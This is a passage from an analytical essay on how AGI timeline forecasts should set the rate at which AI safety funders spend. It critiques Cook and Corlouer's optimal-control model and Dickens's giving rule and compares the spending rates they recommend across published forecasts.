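| Growth of capital eventually | 8.5% a year | 3–15% | Historical returns on US shares |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5–5% | Judgement about other catastrophes |
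| Exponent on research spending | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 | Judgement |
| Exponent on influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | Judgement |
| Yearly loss of research | 3% | 1–20% | Guess about how long research stays useful |

Cook chose these values, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook and Corlouer say that each input got at least five minutes' thought, and some got no more than that.

The first two inputs went out of date within weeks. The $32.3 billion included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the following month. Without that money, 15% of the total is about $2.3 billion, and growth since 2015 is about 6% a year instead of the 21% given by Cook and Corlouer.

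The figure for research, a loss of 3% a year, has a smaller problem. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of current research on large language models would still be useful in 2050, but a loss of 3% a year leaves 43%. They seem to have counted 38 years from 2022 to 2050 instead of 28. Even leaving 30%, the top of their range, requires a loss of about 4.3% a year, which would make early research a little less valuable.

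### Finding the best schedule

Cook and Corlouer solve for two curves, one for research spending and one for influence spending, whereas Dickens's program had to find 20 numbers, one for each decade. They find the curves with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

The method gives each stock a *shadow value*, which is how much one more unit of it would add to U at a given moment. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar kept in the fund all add the same amount to U. Otherwise, the funder could do better by moving money to whichever adds the most.

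These conditions determine how spending and the shadow values change over time, but not where the shadow values start. The funder does know that stocks begin at their 2022 levels, and that by the end of the period the money should be gone and further research and influence should have no value. A standard numerical solver starts with a guess at all the curves and adjusts them until they satisfy the equations throughout and match the known values at both ends. It can find a schedule that is better than similar schedules but not the best overall. Cook and Corlouer search further to avoid this, but can't guarantee that they found the best one.

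A simplified case shows how the timeline distribution affects the answer. Suppose that the funder buys only research, that the hazard rate h is constant, and that each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success. The best schedule then follows the formula that Dickens used in 2020, with 0.7 for the steepness of diminishing returns and h + d for the discount rate:

spending rate = (h + d − 0.3r) / 0.7

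With 8.5% growth and a 2% discount rate, a hazard rate of 4% gives a spending rate of 4.9% of remaining capital a year. The October 2022 Metaculus quartiles imply roughly that hazard rate up to 2040. The mid-2026 quartiles imply a near-term hazard rate of 15%, which would give a spending rate of about 21%. These are new calculations from a simplified version of the equations, not runs of the full model.

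In the simplified formula, faster growth of capital lowers the spending rate because waiting earns a higher return. In the full model, Cook and Corlouer found that faster growth raises it. The S-curve is the most likely reason, since a richer funder can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while a poorer one has to save up first.

### The nine cases

The main results combine three timeline distributions with three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have a 25% chance of going well, and the steepness l is 0.20. These values are 10% and 0.10 in the medium case, and 4% and 0.05 in the hard case.

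The rates below are averages for 2022 to 2030.

| | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other point used in the fit | 25% by 2027 | 75% by 2060 | 75% by 2075 |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 (new calculation) | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| Best spending rate, easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Best spending rate, medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Best spending rate, hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer give the rates as percentages of the funder's endowment, which must mean remaining capital. On their growth assumptions, a funder who spent 22% of *starting* capital every year would run out of money in eight years, so 35% would be impossible.

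The text gives inconsistent spending rates for the hard case. For a 2050 median, one paragraph gives about 6.5% and another about 5%. A third passage, which compares the hard and easy cases, implies 6% for a 2040 median and 9% for a 2050 median. These last two figures may be swapped, because they imply that a funder who expects AGI later should spend faster, which is the opposite of the trend everywhere else. The ranking of the nine cases is more reliable than any single rate in the bottom row.

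Spending splits about evenly between research and influence in all nine cases. After 2030, influence spending falls faster than research spending, probably because competition has made influence expensive.

The fund can grow even at some of these high spending rates, because capital in the model grows by an average of about 14% a year between 2022 and 2030. A funder who spends 12% a year ends the period with about a fifth more money than at the start, while one who spends 35% has less than a fifth left. If capital grew at 5% a year, spending 12% would shrink the fund quickly. When Cook and Corlouer ran the model with slower growth, the optimal spending rates were lower, but still above both the growth rate and what funders were actually spending.

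None of the three timeline distributions exactly matches a published forecast. The 2040 case comes closest, with the same median and lower quartile (2030) as the October 2022 Metaculus forecast, but an upper quartile of 2060 instead of 2072. The middle column is therefore the closest to a Metaculus calibration, and its best rate ranges from 8% to 18% depending on how hard AI safety is.

The 2050 case is similarly close to Cotra's 2020 model in the early years, with a 9% chance by 2030 against Cotra's 8%. It then rises faster, reaching 75% by 2075, while Cotra's curve reaches only 78% by 2100. No case represents the current Metaculus forecast, which had a median wait of 4.4 years in mid-2026. Even the 2030 case has a median wait of eight years from its 2022 start.

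### Why difficulty can raise or lower spending

If the problem is harder, the optimal spending rate rises from 25% to 35% a year when AGI is likely soon, but falls when the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer point out this reversal without fully explaining it, but the S-curve may explain it.

The next table gives the chance of success after the funder adds some preparedness to the 2022 level. These are new calculations from the logistic formula and the inputs for each case.

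| Preparedness added | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 units | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 20 units | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| 40 units | Over 99% | 86% | 24% |

In the easy case, the first ten units add 46 percentage points and the next ten add 24. The funder gains most from the early work, so some early spending is worthwhile even if AGI is probably decades away. Even with short timelines, the funder doesn't need to spend everything at once, because a moderate amount already gets most of the benefit.

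In the hard case, the first ten units add only about two points, and each further ten adds more than the last. It takes about 64 units to reach a 50% chance, compared with 5.5 in the easy case. Because a little preparedness is nearly useless, the funder should aim to have a lot of it when AGI is most likely to arrive. If that's within a decade, the funder has to spend heavily now. If it's 20 or 30 years away, the funder can let the money grow first, since much of the influence bought today would have decayed by then.

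The amount of money matters for the same reason. With ten times the standard $4 billion, the funder spends much faster and heads straight for the steep part of the curve. With a tenth of it, the funder saves. An older copy of the article has a readable table of results for different starting amounts, from which Cook and Corlouer get these values of U:

| Starting capital | Value of U |
|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 |
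| $400 million | 0.092 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 |

Losing half of the money cuts the result by almost a third. The movement lost roughly half of its money when FTX collapsed, so the recommended rates should probably have come down.

In a few cases, the funder should save even if its median date for AGI is 2030. Cook and Corlouer give an example with a current chance of success of 0.1%, a discount rate of 0.5%, and research that easily substitutes for influence. Preparing for early AGI is then close to hopeless, so the money does more good if it is saved for the possibility that AGI comes late. Conversely, even with a 2050 median, the funder should spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence, because influence will soon cost far more.

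In another of Cook and Corlouer's tests, spending rises if existing research makes new research cheaper, which is unsurprising, but it also rises if existing research makes new research more expensive. The second result has no obvious explanation, and they left it for later work.

### How much the funder gains

Cook and Corlouer compare each optimal spending schedule with that of a funder who spends 4% of remaining capital every year, half on research and half on influence.

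| Increase in U over a constant 4% | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Median 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| Median 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These gains are relative. If the best schedule gives a U of 0.317, a 14.9% gain means the 4% schedule gives 0.276, about four percentage points less. In the hard case with a 2050 median, a funder could ignore the model and lose almost nothing.

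Cook and Corlouer call the gains lower bounds because better schedules may exist, and because they count the 4% funder's results after 2100 but end the best schedules in that year. The figures in their text are less reliable than those in the table. They give the gain as 15% to 50% in one place and 18% to 40% in another. For the medium case with a 2040 median, they give around 30% in the text but 14.9% in the table.

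They also compare the best schedules with spending exactly what the fund earns each year, and usually find a gain of 5% to 15%. The largest gain, 15%, is in the hard case with a 2030 median. The gain over a constant 4% in that case is only 12.3%, so spending 4% must do better than spending all the growth, even though the best rate is 35%. The different end dates may explain part of this. Either way, it's a reason not to treat small differences between schedules as meaningful.

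They estimated that actual spending was even lower, at most about 3% a year. Open Philanthropy had about $17.8 billion and spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If at least a sixth of its money was for AI risk, it spent at most 2.7% of that share (the article gives 2.6%). The FTX Future Fund had granted about $31 million, or at most 1.9% if a tenth of its money was for AI risk. Both percentages depend heavily on the assumed share, because neither funder held separate funds for AI.

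### The Monte Carlo runs

The nine cases treat every input as known. After a commenter suggested a Monte Carlo simulation, Cook published one in November 2022. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and searches for the single spending rule that does best on average across the draws. The growth rate of capital is also random, so the fund can lose money in some years.

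The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% of capital a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and about 6% afterwards. Cook also tried four periods but warns against taking that result too seriously. All the results are preliminary because the simulation used few samples.

These rates are far below most of the nine cases. They even include the constant 4% that served as the poor alternative in the original comparison. Several differences between the two exercises could explain this:

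- A constant rate has to suit every year. In the nine cases, the funder can spend quickly this decade and more slowly later.
- A rule for all the draws can't use information about any one of them. Spending 30% a year is excellent if AGI comes in 2030, but leaves almost nothing if it comes in 2050.
- Many draws have slower growth than the standard 20%, or less starting capital, and both lower the best rate.
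- Averaging over many S-curves with different midpoints gives a flatter curve, so there is less to gain from racing towards one steep part.

If the last of these matters most, the simplified formula should be a fair guide. Its 4.9% for a 4% hazard rate falls within Cook's range, but this could be a coincidence because many other inputs varied.

Cook didn't run each change separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But for a funder who is unsure about difficulty, growth and returns, the simulation is a better guide than any one of the nine cases. It still supports Cook's view that actual spending was too low, but the shortfall is a factor of about two instead of four or more.

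In a later note on patient philanthropy, Cook is confident that AI risk funders should spend faster, mainly because of AGI timelines. Cook would almost certainly favour spending less if AGI were unlikely to arrive this century.

### The fire alarm and the units of money

The model has an optional *fire alarm*, a final period in which funders know that AGI is near and can spend some of their remaining money. Cook and Corlouer leave it out of their main runs. When they include it, they assume by default that it lasts half a year, roughly the lead that a cautious developer holding back a finished AGI might have over a less cautious one. The funder can spend only 10% of its money in that time, because some of the rest may be hard to sell quickly or the funder may not be sure that the alarm is real.

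Cook and Corlouer expect last-minute spending to achieve little. They lower the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05, because few people would have access to the finished system and the most useful work could happen only in secure facilities. They also lower the exponent on influence from 0.2 to 0.1. Even so, a six-month alarm in which the funder spends 10% of its money raises U by 36%, and a one-year alarm in which it spends 20% raises U by 56%.

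Philip Trammell found an error in the model: the value of spending during the alarm, relative to spending before it, wrongly depends on the unit of money. Switching from millions of dollars to single dollars makes every spending figure a million times as large. This multiplies the research bought before the alarm by a million to the power 0.3, or about 63, and the research bought during the alarm by a million to the power 0.05, or about 2. Spending before the alarm then looks roughly 30 times better relative to spending during it, although the actual amounts spent are the same. Dickens's model had a similar problem with the logarithm of leftover money.

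Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the nine main cases, which have no alarm. The Monte Carlo runs do include an alarm, but they already use the same exponents before and during it. The model also measures money in millions, and with amounts in the hundreds or thousands, a lower exponent does at least lower returns, as intended. Cook proposed fixing the problem by using the same exponent throughout and multiplying returns during the alarm by a constant. The 36% and 56% gains are the results most in doubt, and Cook later reported not having recalculated them with a corrected method.

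It's also unclear whether an alarm should make a funder spend faster or slower beforehand. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that an alarm increased earlier spending, perhaps because it has a similar effect to having more money. But Cook expected the Monte Carlo spending rates to be higher without an alarm. Cook's expectation is more intuitive, since a chance to spend later makes saving more attractive, and the opposite finding comes from runs that contain the units error.

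### One funder or many

After only a quick read, Trammell thought the model's overall approach was largely right for someone who can direct the entire AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. Trammell suggested that anyone who wants a number should start from this model and check the details very carefully.

Assuming a single funder is a deeper problem than the units. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. If a large funder gives less whenever someone else gives more, a small donor's gift may only change who pays. Modelling these responses requires game theory, which quickly becomes unmanageable in a model this complex. Trammell's work treats the timing of spending as a simple game, which is partly why it reaches different conclusions. Trammell wasn't sure which simplification is closer to the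 truth for AI safety.

Cook conceded this was a fair point. The project began with a narrower field, the prevention of extreme suffering caused by AI, which had more or less one large funder. Cook still thought one funder was a good enough approximation for AI risk as a whole, because the main donors share a goal. Cook also guessed that their work doesn't change AI companies' behaviour much.

That guess is awkward for a model in which half the money is spent on influencing those companies. Cook presumably meant that companies don't respond by cutting their own safety work. But the model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, or hasten it by drawing attention to the technology. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge both possibilities but expect them to make little difference, at least for short timelines.

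Cook and Corlouer consider the omission of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Universities and companies also study AI safety, but in the model R grows only when the funder pays. The omission is harmless if outsiders do very little research, while the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. Between these extremes, outside work could have opposing effects on when the funder should spend, since it could make the funder's own research redundant or raise preparedness to the point where extra money does the most good.

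### Harm from spending too fast

In the model, more spending always helps, but each extra dollar does less good than the one before. In the medium case with a 2040 median, the best rate is 12%. A funder who moves from 4% to 12% in the first year triples spending, from $160 million to $480 million. This buys 39% more new research, and the last dollar does a bit less than half as much good as the last dollar spent at the 4% rate.

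One commenter on the article thought that a 5% to 35% gain for the whole movement from one simple change sounded wonderful, but that lowering the bar for grants that far seemed like a terrible idea, so something in the model had to be wrong. After a reply suggested that much higher spending might have very low or even negative returns, the commenter settled on two possible reasons. Effective altruism might get a reputation for wasting money, or funders might have already paid for all the projects worth funding.

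Cook and Corlouer partly agree. They note that funders seemed short of grantmakers and of good projects that could absorb a lot of money, and that the model keeps diminishing returns fixed over time. Funders could start new projects and hire more grantmakers, which would let them spend larger sums well in later years. Increasing spending gradually would do better in a version where returns depend on past spending, but that version would need more inputs and might be too hard to solve.

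This objection is strongest against the highest rates. Spending 35% of $4 billion means $1.4 billion in the first year, more than twelve times the $111 million that Cook and Corlouer count in grants from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. It is hard to believe that a small research field could have used that much well in 2022. The objection is much weaker against the Monte Carlo result of about 8%, or $320 million, though that is still almost three times the existing grants.

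### The capacity model

The article's appendix contains a second model, in which the main resource is the community's *capacity*, meaning its skills, people, trust and knowledge as well as its money. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The community can use up some of it on "crunching", which is urgent work that helps directly but goes out of date, with only 37% of it still useful after two years. The chance of success is again an S-curve, but it now depends on how much useful crunch work exists when AGI arrives.

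Cook and Corlouer find that the community should crunch with 5% to 10% of its capacity each year if the median is 2030, and with up to about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. They present this as support for a higher spending rate, but the comparison is loose. Training a researcher costs money, so it counts as spending in the main model, but in this model it adds to capacity. So a community that crunches with 3% of its capacity might be spending a much larger share of its money.

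In every case, crunching peaks *after* the single most likely year for AGI. One commenter thought this was counterintuitive enough to be a possible reason to reject the model, but it follows from the assumptions. After the most likely year, the chance of AGI falls only slowly each year while capacity keeps growing by at least 20% a year, so it is better to wait a little longer. The growth rate is the weak assumption, as it was when Dickens assumed a 20% return on recruiting.

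## How far the recommended rates diverge

Recommended spending in the published models ranges from nothing to 35% of capital a year. Dickens's 2021 model gives zero for several decades when the median date for AGI is a century away, and the Cook and Corlouer model gives 35% when AGI is probably close and safety is hard. These results come from different models and different forecasts, so the range alone doesn't show which difference matters more.

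### Matching forecasts to published runs

The table pairs each forecast with the published run whose dates are most similar. "New match" means that nobody ran the model on that forecast, so the row shows only the result for a similar case.

| Forecast | Median | Nearest published run | Rate per year | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2020 | 2043 | Dickens's 2020 formula, with η = 1 | 3% | Dickens |
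| Early expert surveys | About 2050 | Dickens's 2021 model | 3% at the peak | Dickens |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | 2052 | Cook and Corlouer, 2050 case | 5–15% | New match |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 2040 | Cook and Corlouer, 2040 case | 8–18% | New match |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2040 | Cook and Corlouer, 2040 case | 8–18% | New match |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | 2047 | Cook and Corlouer, 2050 case | 5–15% | New match |
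| Expert panel, 2026 | About 2057 | Cook and Corlouer, 2050 case | 5–15% | New match |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | November 2030 | Cook and Corlouer, 2030 case | 25–35% | New match |

Dickens made both of the direct links and used only the median each time. Cook did one more direct run in December 2022, putting a Metaculus forecast into the larger model. Cook published the chances of success and a chart of the spending schedule but did not state a spending rate.

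The 2026 expert panel's forecast fits the 2050 case well when both are measured in years from their starting dates. The panel puts the chance of AGI at about 20% within 13 years, 40% within 24 and 60% within 39. The corresponding chances in the 2050 case, which starts in 2022, are 21%, 44% and 64%. The 2023 survey fits badly in the early years, with a 10% chance by 2027 compared with 3% in the 2050 case.

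The 2030 case matters most today, but it is the worst match. It gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in its first year, unlike the current Metaculus forecast. Running the model on that forecast might well give a recommended rate above 35%, but this is hard to predict because the optimal plan is sometimes to save money for late AGI when safety is very hard.

### Changing the forecast and changing the model

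Both models have runs with medians near 2030 and 2050, so it's possible to compare the two models at the same median, or the two medians within the same model. The table uses the yearly equivalents of the rates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* for the 2021 model and the medium-difficulty case for the 2022 model.

| | Median about 2050 | Median about 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
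| Dickens's 2021 model | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9 |
| Cook and Corlouer, medium difficulty | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Ratio | 2.9 | 4.5 | |

Moving the median AGI date 20 years earlier multiplies the recommended rate by two or three. Switching models has a somewhat larger effect, multiplying the rate by three to four and a half.

The comparison is rough because Dickens's figure for 2050 is a peak, which may not come until decades later, while Cook and Corlouer average their rates over 2022 to 2030. If the 2021 model recommends less than its peak for the 2020s, the gap between the models is wider than it looks. Much of the gap probably comes from assumptions unrelated to AGI dates, such as capital that grows by 20% a year in one model and money that keeps its value after AGI in the other.

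The recommended rate also depends on how difficult AI safety is. With a median forecast of 2050, Cook and Corlouer's rates range from a little above Dickens's 3% if safety is hard to 15% if it is easy. Moving the median from 2050 to 2030 raises the rate by about two thirds if safety is easy and roughly sixfold if it is hard, so the choice of forecast affects the spending rate less for someone who thinks the problem is easy.

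The two approaches' recommended rates are closest when Cook treats difficulty and most other inputs as uncertain. Those Monte Carlo runs gave a best constant rate of 4% to 6%, which overlaps with Dickens's rates for medians between 10 and 30 years away. So part of the apparent disagreement between the models comes from treating uncertain inputs as known.

### Dickens's rule for a single donor

Applying one simple method to every forecast isolates the effect of the forecast more cleanly. Dickens published a suitable method in May 2026. Dickens had a donor-advised fund (an account for money already committed to charity) and wanted to know how much of it to give away each year.

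The rule starts from a donor who knows when AGI will arrive and gives the same amount every year until then, after which the money no longer matters. The effects of early donations can compound, but later donations benefit from better information, so a donor who can't tell which matters more can reasonably spread the money out.

If the date is uncertain, the donor splits the fund among the possible dates in proportion to their probabilities and spends each part evenly up to its own date. Dickens gives an example in which AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 10 years:

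- Half of the fund is for the 5-year date. Spending a fifth of that half each year uses 10% of the whole fund.
- The other half is for the 10-year date. Spending a tenth of it each year uses 5% of the whole fund.
- The donor therefore gives 15% of starting wealth a year for five years and, if AGI hasn't arrived, 5% a year for the next five.

The total is 75% plus 25%, or the whole fund. For a full timeline distribution p(t), the giving rate at time T, as a share of starting wealth, is

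D(T) = ∫ p(t) / t dt, taken over all dates t later than T

The share given in the first year is then the average of 1/t over the whole distribution, with 1/t capped at 1 for waits shorter than a year because the donor can't give away more than they have.

The rule ignores investment returns, which could move the first-year figure in either direction because they would pay for larger equal donations but would also be a reason to wait. Dickens also considered modelling the trade-off between early and late giving explicitly, mixing several timeline distributions, and allowing for a gradual transition to advanced AI, but none seemed useful enough to justify the extra complexity.

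For the 5-or-10-year example, Dickens's heuristic gives 15% a year and then 5%, very close to the optimum of 16% and then 4% under the square-root rule from the first section. But the square-root rule assumes that a funder's own spending lowers the value of the next dollar. That is true of someone who controls most of the field's money but hardly true of a small donor, whose best year for giving depends mostly on what everyone else is doing. For a small donor, the case for even spending rests on not knowing whether early or late gifts do more good.

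Dickens recommends recalculating before every donation, since the donor will have learned something, if only that AGI hasn't arrived yet. But recalculating also makes the donor bet more heavily on the early date without becoming more confident in it. If the donor in the example recalculates each year and learns nothing else, the donations in the first five years come to 15%, 15.3%, 16.0%, 17.3% and 21.3% of starting wealth, leaving only 3% a year for the last five. This happens because the original plan spends the 5-year half faster than the 10-year half, and each recalculation divides the remaining money equally again.

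### The same rule on every forecast

With a log-normal distribution, the first-year share has a simple formula if the cap is ignored:

average of 1/t = e^(σ²/2) / median wait

The 2020 biological-anchors curve has a 10% chance of AGI by 2031 and, as Epoch AI also reports, a median of 2052. From 2022, these dates are 9 and 30 years away, so σ is (ln 30 − ln 9) / 1.28, or 0.94. Then e^(σ²/2) is about 1.55, and dividing by 30 gives 5.2%. The cap makes almost no difference, because AGI has almost no chance of arriving within a year under this distribution.

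A wider spread of possible waits raises first-year giving. Dickens's charts use a median wait of seven years and show first-year giving of around 20%. A log-normal distribution with that median gives the same figure when σ is about 0.85. With a σ of 1.4, which is more typical of recent Metaculus forecasts, first-year giving rises to 27%.

(Dickens got a similar 20% from a Pareto distribution, which has an even longer tail of late dates, with a minimum wait of three years. Over the whole distribution, those inputs give an average of only 15%. The higher figure probably comes from cutting the distribution off at a final year and rescaling the rest.)

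The survey rows below include *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which is not one of the Grace surveys. It reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level or high-level machine intelligence by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. The Metaculus quartiles for late October 2025 are October 2028, June 2033 and June 2045. They appear alongside a related question by Anthony (2020).

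All the rates in the next table are new calculations from log-normal fits. The last column gives the best first-year rate under the square-root rule, again without investment returns. For a smooth distribution, each year's spending in the best plan under this rule is proportional to the square of the chance that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

| Forecast | Seen from | Dickens's rule, first year | Square-root optimum, first year |
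|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2019 | 2022 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | 2022 | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Researcher survey, 2022 | 2022 | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2022 | 11–14% | 6–7% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | 2023 | 10% | 4.8% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | August 2025 | 26–30% | 14–17% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2025 | 26% | 14% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2026 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
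| Metaculus, October 2026 | October 2026 | 38–41% | 23–26% |

The Metaculus ranges come from fitting different pairs of quartiles. The waits in the last row start in late October 2026, when Metaculus was still showing its July quartiles. If they start at the beginning of July instead, Dickens's rule gives 36% to 37%.

In 2022, a funder's choice of forecast could multiply the first-year rate by more than three under Dickens's rule and by about two under the square-root optimum, similar to the effect of moving the median by 20 years in the full models. In 2026, the Metaculus forecast gives a rate about seven times the expert panel's under Dickens's rule and about six times under the square-root optimum. A funder in 2022 could reasonably have worried more about the choice of model, but in 2026 the choice between these two forecasts matters more.

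The panel's rate is low even though its experts expect fairly rapid progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 AI will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' date is 2028 and the public's is 2037. The experts evidently expect a long gap between such software skill and general agreement that AGI exists.

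Dickens's rule is very sensitive to early dates. In the October 2026 row, the fitted curves give AGI a 15% to 18% chance of arriving within a year, and the rule sets aside that whole share of the fund for the first year. This accounts for roughly two fifths of the recommended rate. Without the cap, the curve through the lower quartile and median would give 83%. The square-root optimum is lower because it doesn't set money aside for a single year this way. Each extra dollar spent in that year buys less than the one before, so the funder does better to keep some back.

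The same sensitivity explains why Dickens's rule gives 10% for the 2023 survey but 5.2% for biological anchors, even though their medians are only five years apart. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey, whereas biological anchors reach 10% nine years after 2022. The square-root optimum gives 4.8% for the survey and 4.2% for biological anchors, much closer to what their medians would suggest.

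The recommended rate also depends on which question the researchers answered. Their 2023 forecast for full automation of labour gives 3.1% under Dickens's rule, less than a third of the HLMI figure. Answers can also change when a question is repeated. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a smaller panel's median was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019. Measured from 2022, the later forecast gives a rate of 2.5%.

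Two forecasts have enough published points to check the log-normal fits. Spreading the probability evenly between Cotra's published percentiles gives a first-year share of 5.9%, compared with 5.2% from the log-normal. The same method gives between 4% and 5% for the 2019 survey, compared with 3.9%. Both are slightly higher because the log-normal puts very little probability in the first few years.

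Dickens's rule gives rates of 16% for a 2030 median, 10% for 2040 and 5.6% for 2050 when it uses the exact timeline distributions from Cook and Corlouer's three cases. The medium-difficulty rates from Cook and Corlouer's full model are 30%, 12% and 10%. One set of figures covers a single year and the other averages eight, but moving the median from 2050 to 2030 raises the rate by almost the same proportion, 2.8-fold under the rule and threefold in the full model. A funder who only wants to know how a new forecast should change an existing spending rate may not need the full model.

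### What planning on the wrong forecast costs

A large difference in recommended rates doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in results. Cook examined this in December 2022, using the Cook and Corlouer model with two timeline distributions: one with a median of 2027, and the Metaculus forecast, whose median was then 2039.

Cook first found the best schedule for each distribution and then calculated how well that schedule would do if the other distribution were correct. Intermediate views were mixtures of the two distributions.

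| Weight on the 2027-median forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

The values of U for medium difficulty are below. U is the probability of success after discounting for other catastrophes. In the capacity model, a community chooses between building up its skills and using them on urgent work.

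| | 2027-median forecast is correct | Metaculus forecast is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Spending model, schedule for 2027 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Spending model, schedule for Metaculus | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Capacity model, schedule for 2027 | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Capacity model, schedule for Metaculus | 0.113 | 0.217 |

In the spending model, a funder who was certain of the Metaculus forecast and becomes certain of the 2027 median can raise U 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213, by changing schedules. A funder who changes their mind in the opposite direction can raise it 35%, from 0.127 to 0.172.

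Cook's summary reverses these, giving a 40% gain for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. This contradicts both the values of U and Cook's analysis, which finds that the largest gains go to people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines. The discrepancy between 35% and 40% is harder to explain, though it may be rounding.

Expecting AGI too early is probably a worse mistake than expecting it too late. A funder who expects AGI in 2027 spends most of the fund within a few years. If AGI takes until the 2040s, much of the influence that money bought will have faded, and there will be little left to replace it. A funder who wrongly expects a long wait has at least done some work by the time AGI arrives. The difference is greater in the capacity model, with gains of about 19% in one direction and 47% in the other (Cook gives 18% and 45%), because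 capacity grows faster than money and using it up early forgoes more growth.

If a funder had to choose between the two schedules in the table, the faster 2027 schedule would be the better choice when the 2027-median forecast had at least a 56% chance of being correct. In the capacity model, the threshold is 77%. These thresholds are new calculations from the values above, and a real funder could do better with a schedule designed for a mixture of the two forecasts.

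Cook found little or no gain from updating the spending schedule when the weight on short timelines changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little when it moved between 40% and 60%. Near the best schedule, small changes in spending have almost no effect on the result, so a slightly wrong forecast does very little harm. In the middle of the mixture table, 10 points of weight move the median by only about a year, and forecasters who disagree by that much can use the same spending plan.

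In the spending model, a small increase in the weight on short timelines sometimes shifts the best schedule sharply towards early spending. Someone who is wrongly confident in short timelines loses most when safety is hard, while most schedules do fairly well when it is easy.

Switching to the right schedule adds a modest amount to U in absolute terms, 3.5 percentage points in one direction and 4.5 in the other. Cook compares the largest gains with what the community could achieve by moving from its actual spending to the best schedule. Cook was less confident in these results than in the original ones, and expected a model that allows for more uncertainty to give smaller gains in the same directions.

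In 2022 the disagreement about timelines didn't affect the immediate advice, at least in this model. Actual spending was well below even the schedule for the Metaculus forecast, so Cook thought funders should spend more whichever forecast they believed. Cook also thought the gain from switching to short timelines might be larger in practice than in the model. When everyone else is spending too slowly, a funder who becomes convinced AGI is close can still find good unfunded projects.

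Improving a forecast takes time away from other work, and Cook added a toy model of this tradeoff, warning that it was highly flawed. A reconstruction of the basic arithmetic supposes that N years remain and that thinking about timelines for T of them makes the rest 20% more productive. The thinking is worthwhile when 1.2 × (N − T) is greater than N, so T can be up to a sixth of the time left, or one year out of six. But the 20% gain comes from moving from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other. Nobody can know in advance that their research will change their mind that much, or in which direction, so the time worth spending is normally much less.

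### Funders of other causes

Cook also built a separate model of how AGI timelines could affect spending on global health and animal welfare. It divides projects into *fast* ones, such as pain relief, whose benefits come within a year, and *slow* ones, such as education or animal welfare laws, whose benefits build up over many years. The model assumes that the benefits of slow projects stop when AGI arrives. Each year, the funder chooses how much to spend on each type. If the funder gets a year's warning of AGI, all the remaining money goes to fast projects.

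In Cook's main example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast projects do five times as much good in the first year as the best slow ones, but only a quarter as much in the long run. With these numbers, a dollar does more good on a fast project only if AGI arrives within about five and a half years (calculated here without the model's 3% discount rate). If the 50% date moves to 2030 and the 75% date to 2040, more of the optimal spending goes to fast projects.

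Cook concluded, with weak confidence, that these funders should move slightly towards fast projects and spend somewhat sooner. The model is sensitive to its inputs, and Cook meant it as an illustration, not a guide to decisions. One commenter doubted that many funders would use it. The commenter argued that most supporters of these causes probably think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and that anyone who became convinced it was close would do better to help prepare for it than to rush money into short-lived benefits. Cook replied that the causes are worthwhile in their own right, and expected the idea to become more acceptable as AGI got closer.

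## Investment returns, new donors and the value of money after AGI

Two funders can agree that AGI is probably a few years away and still recommend very different spending rates. In August 2026, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputed Will MacAskill's argument that large donors should invest most of their money and give it away during the *intelligence explosion*, a period when AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Manifund reported that an unpublished draft from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, had a large donor giving away perhaps 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a grantmaking programme, thought 30% to 50% was closer to right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, wanted donors to spend as quickly as possible.

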